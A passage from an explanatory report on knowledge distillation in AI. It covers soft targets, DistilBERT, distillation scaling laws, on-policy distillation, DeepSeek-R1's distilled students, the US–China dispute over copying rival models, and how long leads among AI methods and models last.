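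Diffusion would gain much less on these chips. The WSE-3 can do about six operations in the time it takes to read one byte, compared with about 300 for the H100, so an autoregressive model leaves far less of the chip's computing capacity idle. By this rough estimate from peak figures, DiffusionGemma's 13-fold extra arithmetic would make it slower than Gemma 4 on such a chip unless it needed far fewer denoising steps.

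## When does a distilled model beat one trained from scratch?

Developers mostly use distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher, to make small models better than ordinary training would. It also lets image generators skip denoising steps and helps Uno draft text. A distilled model can reach a given quality with less compute than ordinary training if a suitable teacher already exists, but it takes more if the developer has to train the teacher just for one student.

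### Soft targets and temperature

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to compress an ensemble, a group of models whose averaged predictions are better than any one member's. Running ten models for every request takes ten times the compute, so they trained a single model to copy the group's average.

An ordinary image classifier learns from labels that give only the right answer. A trained teacher model gives every possible answer a probability, and Hinton and colleagues argue that much of the useful information is in the probabilities of the wrong answers. For example, a photograph of a BMW has a small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot.

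A classifier first computes a score z for each class and then turns the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. Suppose the teacher's scores for the BMW photograph are 4, 2 and 0.

| Class | Score | Label | Teacher at T = 1 | Teacher at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
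| Garbage truck | 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The student computes its own probabilities at the same temperature, and its loss is −Σ p_i log q_i, where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. After training, it runs at a temperature of 1. Suppose that early in training the student gives car, truck and carrot probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Training on the label would push both wrong scores down equally. Training on the teacher's probabilities at T = 2 barely changes the truck score and pushes down only the carrot score, so the student learns from one photograph that cars look more like trucks than like vegetables.

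The temperature matters most when the teacher is nearly certain. The teacher may give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. At T = 1, these probabilities are too small to have much effect on the loss. At T = 20, the teacher gives the first image half as much probability of being a 3 as of being a 2, and about a third as much of being a 7, so the student can learn the difference between the two images.

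Hinton and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained on labels alone made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's probabilities at T = 20, it made 74. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because only the large network was trained with slightly shifted copies of the images and other safeguards against memorising them.

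"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" describes another test, in which the student's training images included no 3s. After the researchers corrected the student's overall bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

Distillation also worked on a speech recogniser similar to the one in Android's voice search. An ensemble of ten models raised accuracy on short slices of sound from 58.9% to 61.1%, and a single distilled model reached 60.8%. The distilled model kept more than 80% of the ensemble's gain with a tenth of its compute per request.

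### DistilBERT

DistilBERT is the best-known early distilled language model. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) built a student with half as many layers as BERT, a language model that learns by filling in blanks. The student started with copies of every second BERT layer and had 66 million parameters to BERT's 110 million. It scored 77.0 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, against BERT's 79.5, and ran about 60% faster on an ordinary processor. The drop in score varied by test. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 59.9%.

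Sanh and colleagues also removed parts of the training one at a time. Dropping the teacher's probabilities lowered the GLUE score by 3.0 points, and starting from random parameters instead of BERT's layers lowered it by 3.7. Dropping the usual fill-in-the-blank loss on real text lowered it by only 0.3. They didn't train a model of the same size without any help from BERT, so the experiment doesn't measure the full gain over training from scratch.

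DistilBERT trained for about 90 hours on eight V100 GPUs, or 720 GPU-hours. That figure excludes the compute Google had already used to train BERT.

### A scaling law for students

Developers of larger models later reported conflicting results. Distillation during pretraining improved models in Google's Gemma family and Nvidia's Minitron family, while another group found that it made them worse. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, set out to explain when it helps. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, and fitted a formula to 697 distillation runs:

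L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · (1 + (L_T / (d₁·L̃_S))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁·f₁) · (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses on real text. N_S is the student's parameter count, and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on D_S tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. The formula predicts the student's loss to within about 1%.

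The law adds a gap to the teacher's loss. The last bracket shrinks the gap for students with more parameters or more text. The middle bracket depends on how the teacher compares with what the student could have learned alone.

The formula includes the teacher's loss but not its size or training data. A large teacher trained briefly and a small one trained for a long time should therefore produce equally good students if their losses are equal, and the small one takes less compute to run.

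Busbridge and colleagues got the best results at a temperature of 1, with students that learned only from the teacher's probabilities. They suggest that earlier researchers needed higher temperatures because their students saw the same examples repeatedly. The student also needs the full set of probabilities. A student with 198 million parameters that learned only the teacher's top choice for each token became overconfident, and more training made this worse.

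### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

As the teacher improved, the loss of a small student fell and then rose. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues explain it with a simplified mathematical model.

Suppose a task consists of four equally important patterns, and a perfect model gives each a weight of 1. The squares of a model's weights can't add up to more than 1.44, so a model that learns more patterns has to give each one a smaller weight. The student has room for only the first two patterns and copies the teacher's weights for them. A model's error is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between its weights and the perfect ones.

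| Patterns the teacher learns | Weight on each | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 1.13 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.52 |

The teacher keeps improving, but from the third pattern on it does so by learning patterns the student has no room for, and it learns the first two less well. Real networks don't have such a simple limit, but Busbridge and colleagues saw the same U-shape when they varied the width of small networks on an artificial puzzle. They saw it again when they gave a teacher of fixed size more training data, so size alone doesn't cause the gap.

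The best teacher depends on the student's size and compute budget. A student that is larger or trained with more compute can make use of a teacher with a lower loss. At small budgets, a weak teacher may be better.

### When distillation needs less compute

Running a model over text takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, a third of what training takes. Training a 1-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter teacher therefore takes about 6 billion FLOP per token for the student and 14 billion for the teacher. Distillation saves compute only if the student reaches its target with less than 30% of the text it would need if trained from scratch.

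Busbridge and colleagues calculated the best way to split a compute budget under several rules for what counts toward it. If the teacher already exists, distillation gives a better student than ordinary training up to a certain compute level, beyond which ordinary training catches up. That level is higher for larger students. A model's size limits how low its loss can go, however much text it is trained on. Their formula for ordinary training puts this floor at about 2.20 for a model with 500 million parameters. A good teacher helps the student approach the floor sooner but doesn't lower it, and a badly chosen teacher leaves the student above it.

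In one example, a student with 500 million parameters reaches a loss of 2.4 with about three quarters of the compute and about two thirds of the tokens that ordinary training needs. In another, a student with 10 billion parameters reaches 2.2 with about half of each. The paper's formula for ordinary training allows a rough conversion of these figures into FLOP.

| Student | Target loss | Ordinary training | Distillation | Compute multiple |
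|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million parameters | 2.4 | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.9 × 10^20 FLOP | 1.3 |
| 10 billion parameters | 2.2 | 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 2 |

*Distillation Scaling Laws* describes these examples as including the teacher's training. That contradicts its main result, so the savings almost certainly apply to a teacher that already exists. The savings are also optimistic, because the calculation could choose a teacher trained on up to 10^17 tokens, far more than any available collection of text, and the best teachers were trained on that maximum.

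The law covers only models trained on one collection of web text, and most of them did little better than chance at mathematics. It also covers only distillation in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Many developers instead train students on text the teacher generated, as DeepSeek did with its R1 model. Busbridge and colleagues expect similar results with this method but did not test it.

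### On-policy distillation

A student that learns from finished text, whether a person or a teacher wrote it, never practises recovering from its own mistakes. If it makes an early error that the teacher wouldn't make, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites a result from earlier research on imitation that, in the worst case, the damage from small errors grows with the square of the answer's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the damage.

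On-policy distillation trains the student on its own answers:

1. The student writes an answer and records the probability p_S it gave each token.
2. The teacher reads the answer in one pass and gives each token its own probability p_T.
3. The program scores each token as log(p_T/p_S).
4. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers that of tokens with negative ones.

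A word scores −2.5 if the student gave it a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.05, and +0.9 if the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.5. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for the whole answer, which doesn't show where the answer went wrong.

*On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example in which a student model with 4 billion parameters was asked how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan. The answer is none, because they melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. A much larger teacher model gave the worst scores to the words that began this wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong answer itself, which was predictable from the words before it.

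Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) made the method widely known. The Qwen3 developers took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's text and continued training it in two ways.

| Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 42.8 | 55.6 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

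On-policy distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU time. It also raised the share of AIME 2024 problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left that share unchanged. The student had learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, as well as becoming more reliable on others.

Thinking Machines repeated the experiment on a similar model. On-policy distillation raised its score on AIME 2024 from 60% to 70%, using about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, including the teacher's compute. Reaching 70% by training on more of the teacher's text would have taken an estimated 9 times as much compute if the text already existed, and 30 times as much if the teacher had to generate it first. Both estimates extrapolate a trend from 400,000 training prompts to 2 million. A teacher with 8 billion parameters,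 the same size as the student, gave slightly better results than one with 32 billion.

Most of the training time goes into generating the student's answers. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), one step took 868 seconds with a single teacher and 1,043 seconds when three other models scored the answers. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that memory can be a harder limit. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, comparing every probability for an answer of 10,000 tokens means handling 1.5 billion numbers for each model. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), most implementations therefore compare only the probabilities of the tokens the student wrote.

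A weakness of this shortcut is that a negative score discourages a word without indicating which one to use instead. The teacher cannot reward a good alternative that the student never writes. If the teacher would begin a proof in either of two ways with equal probability, a student that always picks the first has a loss of only 0.69 under the usual on-policy measure but an infinite loss under the measure in Hinton and colleagues' method.

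In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) found that the usual measure makes students' answers less varied and gives unstable signals where the teacher is unsure. They added the older measure only at the tokens where the teacher is unsure. On six mathematics benchmarks, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 1.4 percentage points for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and by 5.1 points for one with 4 billion. Song and Zheng note that the teacher's guidance can also be poor after the student makes a mistake the teacher would never make.

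### Small models from the same laboratory

Large developers now routinely distil their own small models. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Meta made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 by cutting parts out of Llama 3.1 and then distilling, and Google trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 on a larger teacher's predictions. Google Cloud also sells the *Gemini Distillation Service*, which lets customers use Gemini 3.1 Pro as the teacher and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the student.

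Google's faster and cheaper Flash models owe much to distillation, and each generation roughly matches the previous generation's larger Pro model, according to Search Engine Journal's account of an interview with Jeff Dean. Test results from May 2026 only partly support this. In *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash easily beat the older Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on a benchmark of workplace tasks, with a rating of 1,656 against 1,314. But it trailed on abstract visual puzzles, with 72% against 77%, and on a test of factual knowledge, with 23 points against 33. Improvements other than distillation probably explain part of its lead on workplace tasks.

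OpenAI's "mini" models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI considers it plausible that they have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from (*Keeping up with the GPTs*, 2026). People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models often do worse on questions that need a lot of factual recall, because a small network can copy a way of reasoning more easily than a large store of facts.

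In 2026, several laboratories also began to distil between models of the same size. Reinforcement learning on one skill tends to erode another, so developers train separate experts in mathematics, programming and other fields, then merge them with on-policy distillation. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 was made this way and that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialised teachers. The coding model KAT-Coder-V2 combines five experts, according to *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026). The usual method compares probabilities token by token, so both models need the same vocabulary, which is easier to arrange within one company's family of models than between companies.

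A model can be its own teacher. The software company Cursor gave its Composer 2.5 model a hint describing the behaviour it wanted, then trained the same model to match the resulting answers without the hint, as Hugging Face also reports. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a student learned from its teacher to reason more briefly without losing accuracy, and shorter answers take less compute at inference. The training ran on a single machine with eight GPUs.

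### Does distillation save compute or only move it?

Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training gives a lower loss than distillation when the compute budget includes training the teacher and the teacher is used for only one student, except at very large budgets, where the losses are equal. They consider this unsurprising, because otherwise imitating a model of the text would be a better use of compute than learning from the text directly.

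The compute saved by distilling can offset the teacher's training compute if the teacher is used for enough students. If a teacher took 10^22 FLOP to train, the saving on the student with 10 billion parameters would offset that after about 18 such students, and the saving on the student with 500 million parameters would do so after more than 300. Fewer students are needed when distillation replaces reinforcement learning. If the Qwen3 teacher had itself taken 50,000 GPU-hours, a saving of 16,000 GPU-hours per student would offset that by the fourth student.

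Few developers train a large model only to distill it into a smaller one. Most train it to sell or use, so its compute is already spent when they start on the small model. The relevant comparison is therefore between distilling the small model and training it from scratch.

A student with 10 billion parameters takes a tenth of the arithmetic per token of a teacher with 100 billion. After about three billion tokens of output, that saving exceeds the compute that distillation saved in training. But a model of the same size trained from scratch would need just as little arithmetic per token, so distillation deserves credit only for the better quality at that size, or for the compute it would take to reach that quality some other way. On the evidence here, reaching it another way would take at most about 2 times as much compute in pretraining and about 10 times as much in the training that follows.

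## How far has distillation let rivals catch up with the leading AI models?

A developer that distils its own model can see the teacher's probabilities, but a rival can usually only send the model questions and collect the text of its answers. Training on such answers has given small models much of a stronger model's skill in particular subjects. It has probably also helped Chinese developers narrow the gap with American ones, though how much is disputed.

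### Learning from text alone

The company collects answers from the rival's model (the teacher), throws out the bad ones, and trains its own model (the student) to predict the rest token by token, using the ordinary loss for autoregressive models. The student learns less from each token than it would from the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives "bread" a probability of 0.5 as the next word, "fruit" 0.3 and "cakes" 0.2, a student trained on the text sees only one of those words instead of all three probabilities.

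Over many samples the difference shrinks, because the three words turn up in the right proportions and the average loss is then the same as in Hinton and colleagues' method. But estimating the 0.5 to within about 0.05 takes about 100 samples, and the same passage seldom comes up twice, so the student has to combine evidence from similar passages. Epoch AI points out that, strictly speaking, only training on the probabilities counts as distillation, but developers now use the word for training on sampled text too.

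Text also has advantages. The two models don't need the same vocabulary. The company can keep only the correct answers, so the student learns from work that is better than the teacher's average. The rival's model can also write practice problems, or grade the student's answers to provide a reward for reinforcement learning.

### DeepSeek-R1's students

The best-documented example comes from DeepSeek, which released several distilled models along with its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an intermediate version of R1 wrote several answers to each of a large set of questions, and the team kept the correct and readable ones. Adding some general writing and conversation brought the total to about 800,000 examples, or 4.3 billion tokens. The team then trained open-weight models on these examples for two or three passes.

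DeepSeek owned the teacher, so it could have trained the students on the teacher's probabilities, and Epoch AI says it did. But the published method is ordinary training on written text, so these students are a fair test of what a rival could do without access to those probabilities. The table shows the four students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

| Model | Active parameters | GPQA Diamond | MATH | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
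|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 71.5 | 97.3 | 79.8 | 65.9 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 62.1 | 94.3 | 72.6 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 59.1 | 93.9 | 69.7 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 49.1 | 92.8 | 55.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 33.8 | 83.9 | 28.9 | 16.9 |

On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the smallest student gets less than half of R1's score and only about 9 points more than the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. But it solves 83.9% of MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 74.6% for GPT-4o and 78.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those two large general-purpose models from 2024 score far higher than the student on GPQA.

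The likely reason is that MATH requires a limited set of techniques, while GPQA also requires knowledge of many facts. The same problem limits OpenAI's mini models. Distillation can teach a very small model a narrow skill, but a broad range of abilities requires a bigger model.

The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, though. MATH is so easy for R1 that it leaves little room for a gap, and on the harder AIME problems R1 scores 79.8% while the smallest student scores 28.9%. The two smallest students also started from versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had trained specifically for mathematics, while the larger ones started from general-purpose models.

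R1 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The 32-billion-parameter student therefore needs nearly as much arithmetic per token as R1 and mainly saves memory. The 7-billion-parameter student needs about a fifth of R1's arithmetic, and the smallest needs about a twenty-fifth.

Training the students took little compute. For the largest Qwen student, three passes over 4.3 billion tokens take about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, assuming six FLOP per parameter per token. Epoch AI estimates training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1,600 times as much. The student's figure excludes the compute Alibaba spent on the original Qwen model.

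Guo and colleagues also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. It reached 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, compared with 72.6% and 62.1% for the distilled version. A small model evidently has trouble finding good ways to reason by itself, but can learn them from a larger model's examples.

### Did DeepSeek copy o1 or rediscover its method?

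OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. R1 followed four months later and matched it in mathematics, scoring 79.8% on AIME 2024 against 79.2% for o1's December version. R1 scored lower on GPQA (71.5% against 75.7%) and much lower on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts (30.1% against 47.0%).

Epoch AI guesses that training o1 took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times its estimate for R1. It calls the o1 figure speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute afterwards. The ratio reflects every difference between the two companies' methods, including the design of the underlying language models, so it doesn't measure the value of copying. R1 also cost more than some headlines suggested, because DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 covers 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and related work, but not the training of V3, the language model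 underneath.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages they collected for DeepSeek-V3 included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and say that they didn't add any on purpose. But V3's training text ends in July 2024, two months before o1 came out, so those answers came from earlier models. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users and showed them only a summary, which made the reasoning hard to copy.

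The main evidence for rediscovery is R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek trained from V3's base model by reinforcement learning, with no example answers at all. In each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and a program checked whether the final answers were right. The score of an answer was

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the answer's reward and the other two terms come from the 16 answers to that question. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right answer scores +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6, and training makes answers like the right ones more likely. After 10,400 steps, or 5.3 million answers, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers had also grown much longer, and it had begun to check its own work.

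A second experiment used a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1, so it could not have been trained on o1's output. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. This result is weaker than R1-Zero's but supports the same conclusion.

These are DeepSeek's own accounts, but other researchers can test much of what it says because it published the method and the models. The finished R1 is harder to judge than R1-Zero because its later training reused example answers from V3, and any that came from a rival's model would have influenced R1 too. Most plausibly, DeepSeek worked out the reinforcement learning itself, and copied text may have improved the model's general abilities.

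In any case, DeepSeek learned from OpenAI that long reasoning worked. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because people put serious effort into something once they know it is possible. A small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, came fairly close to matching it within seven months and with about half the compute. Several laboratories likewise built reasoning models within months of o1.

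### Can distillation make up for a tenth of the compute?

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined three ways a company with so much less compute might still compete. Each can close the gap only if it helps the smaller spender much more than the larger one, because a method that helps both equally leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

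Inventing better methods doesn't meet that condition. Testing whether a new method works at scale takes a lot of compute, and the richer companies also pay more for researchers. Copying published methods helps a poorer company catch up, but richer companies can read the same papers. The poorer company also has to train its own model, perhaps for three months, while the leader keeps improving.

Training on the leader's outputs is more promising, because it helps only the company that is behind. Epoch AI estimates that the R1 students needed several times less pretraining compute to reach their scores on GPQA, and over a hundred times less on MATH. The GPQA figure is the better guide for a company that wants a generally capable model. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with six times fewer tokens, but other improvements contributed,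 so distillation saved at most a factor of six. OpenAI's mini models suggest similar savings in parameters.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this that distillation cuts the compute needed severalfold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. If the saving were fourfold, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform like one with two fifths of it. At the rate chips improved from 2023 to 2025, that equals about 3.4 years of hardware progress on a fixed budget, so distillation matters a great deal even if it doesn't close the gap.

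Distillation may help rivals less than it appears to. Distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use, and the leading companies can keep their best models private. Reasoning across many kinds of task also seems to need large-scale reinforcement learning, which a company has to run on its own compute. A model distilled from another company's model mostly follows it, so a company needs better methods or more compute of its own to overtake.

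The estimate is based on a few cases, some measured in tokens and others in parameters. Epoch AI says it can't rule out a poorer company catching up completely, especially after another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models.

### The dispute between the United States and China

American complaints go back at least to R1's launch, when David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers had already seen people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024.

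Anthropic made the most detailed accusations on 23 February 2026, when it reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It traced the accounts through network addresses, payment methods and other records. The token counts in the table assume 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure that Epoch AI takes from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.

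| Company | Exchanges | Approximate tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 billion | Use of tools, programming, computer vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | Programming, use of tools |

The R1 students were trained on 4.3 billion tokens. MiniMax's alleged total is about 30 times that amount, and DeepSeek's is about a third of it. DeepSeek asked Claude in some prompts to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would supply the reasoning that companies usually hide. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

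Anthropic has an interest here as a competitor and a supporter of limits on chip exports to China. It argues that distillation makes those limits look less effective than they are. It acknowledges that distillation is legitimate and common, but objects to the fraud and the breach of its terms. It also says that copied models probably lose the safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons.

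The US government took up the complaint in April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of industrial-scale copying. He also said that the copies lack the full abilities of the originals but sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

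In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA alleged that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

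At private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. A US official gave this account in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents. Distillation isn't illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competitors.

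Some researchers were open about distilling OpenAI's models. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers and turning them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. Alibaba's researchers published a paper on training smaller Qwen models with material from GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

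The two sides disagree most about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike and a critic of Chinese copying, also calls it only part of the reason.

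The public evidence fits the second view better. Counts of accounts and exchanges show that copying took place, but not how much it improved the models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the rival's text. R1-Zero made a large gain that didn't come from a rival's answers, and Epoch AI's estimate implies that other methods account for a good part of a tenfold gap. Borrowing also runs the other way. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models.

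### How developers limit copying, and what it costs users

A single request for training data looks much like any other, so developers look for patterns across many accounts, such as thousands of similar questions about one narrow skill. Anthropic also shares warning signs with other companies. It has tightened identity checks for schools, security researchers and start-ups, the kinds of account that copiers used most, and honest users in those groups have to go through them too. The company doesn't sell Claude in China.

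The September advisory also recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers so that the text is less useful as training data, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic is developing similar measures and aims to avoid making the service worse for legitimate customers, which depends on accurate detection. If a system wrongly flagged one in a thousand honest accounts, a service with ten million such accounts would give 10,000 customers worse answers, probably without their knowing.

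Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model harder to copy, but users then can't follow how it reached an answer or find where it went wrong. A company can also offer its strongest model only to selected customers, which protects the model better than any filter but leaves everyone else with a weaker one.

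## How long did the leads last, and what ended them?

In each of the five cases below, another group got comparable results with the same method within seven months. The methods stayed ahead of other techniques for much longer, and three of the five were still ahead in December 2026. Months are counted from the first public result.

| Method | First public result | Early comparable result by another group | First different method to pass it |
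|---|---|---|---|
| Neural radiance fields | NeRF, March 2020 | NeRF++, October 2020 (7 months) | Gaussian splatting, August 2023 (41 months), on speed at similar quality |
| Gaussian splatting | August 2023 | Mip-Splatting, November 2023 (3 months) | None, still ahead after 40 months |
| Image diffusion | DDPM, June 2020 | DDIM, October 2020 (4 months) | StyleGAN-XL, February 2022 (20 months); diffusion retook the lead in December 2022 |
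| Text diffusion | Mercury Coder, February 2025 | Gemini Diffusion, an experimental Google DeepMind model, May 2025 (3 months) | None for one user on one GPU, still ahead after 22 months |
| Reasoning models | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 (4 months) | None, still ahead after 27 months |

Other groups may have matched some of these methods sooner, so the intervals in the third column are upper limits. The last column depends on what counts as passing a method. Plenoxels matched NeRF's quality without a neural network after 21 months, but it kept NeRF's rendering formula, so it counts as a radiance field in the table. On image quality alone, splatting first narrowly passed the best radiance field in January 2025, 58 months after NeRF. The tetrahedral meshes of 2026 could end splatting's lead, though the results so far mostly show them beating other meshes.

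Image diffusion led on ImageNet for only nine months before StyleGAN-XL passed it. Text diffusion's lead is the narrowest of the five. Autoregressive models still do better when a GPU serves many users, and one running on Cerebras's much larger chips had already exceeded Mercury Coder's speed.

### Turnover among language models

A language model combines many methods, so a ranking of models shows how long a developer's overall advantage lasts. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score at every level of the index, so the index can still compare models after the best ones reach top marks on older tests. The original GPT-4 scores about 126 points and GPT-5 scores 150.

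GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release on 14 March 2023, by Epoch AI's count. The next longest lead, o1's, lasted 98 days. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models led the index, for a median of about seven weeks each. The table shows the six longest leads, with successors inferred from release dates.

| Model | Days in the lead | Model that ended the lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 352 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) |
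| o1 (OpenAI) | 98 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 96 | o1 (OpenAI) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 84 | o1-mini (OpenAI) |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 61 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | 58 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |

Half of these leads ended when the same company released a newer model. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, together led for 194 days before a rival passed them, about twice as long as o1 led by itself. The median lead of seven weeks therefore understates how long a company stays ahead.

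It also counts very small differences. GPT-5 Pro displaced GPT-5 with 150.5 points against 150.0, although the uncertainty on each score is several points wide. Epoch AI says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. The scores also change because Epoch AI refits the index as it adds benchmarks and models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points in mid-September 2026, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 169 five weeks later.

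How long a lead lasts depends on how fast the field is moving. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a half-point lead would last about two weeks and a five-point lead about four months. Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead on 9 November 2026 with 174 points, five more than GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-4 was far ahead of other models when it came out, and most steps between leaders have become smaller since then, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

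### How far open-weight models trail

Another measure of a lead is how long the best open-weight models take to reach the level of the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at three months. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found four. The calculation repeats these steps for every day in the period:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
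2. Compare it with every model that has led the index.
3. Find the latest date on which the leader was not significantly better than the open-weight model. The lag is the time since that date.

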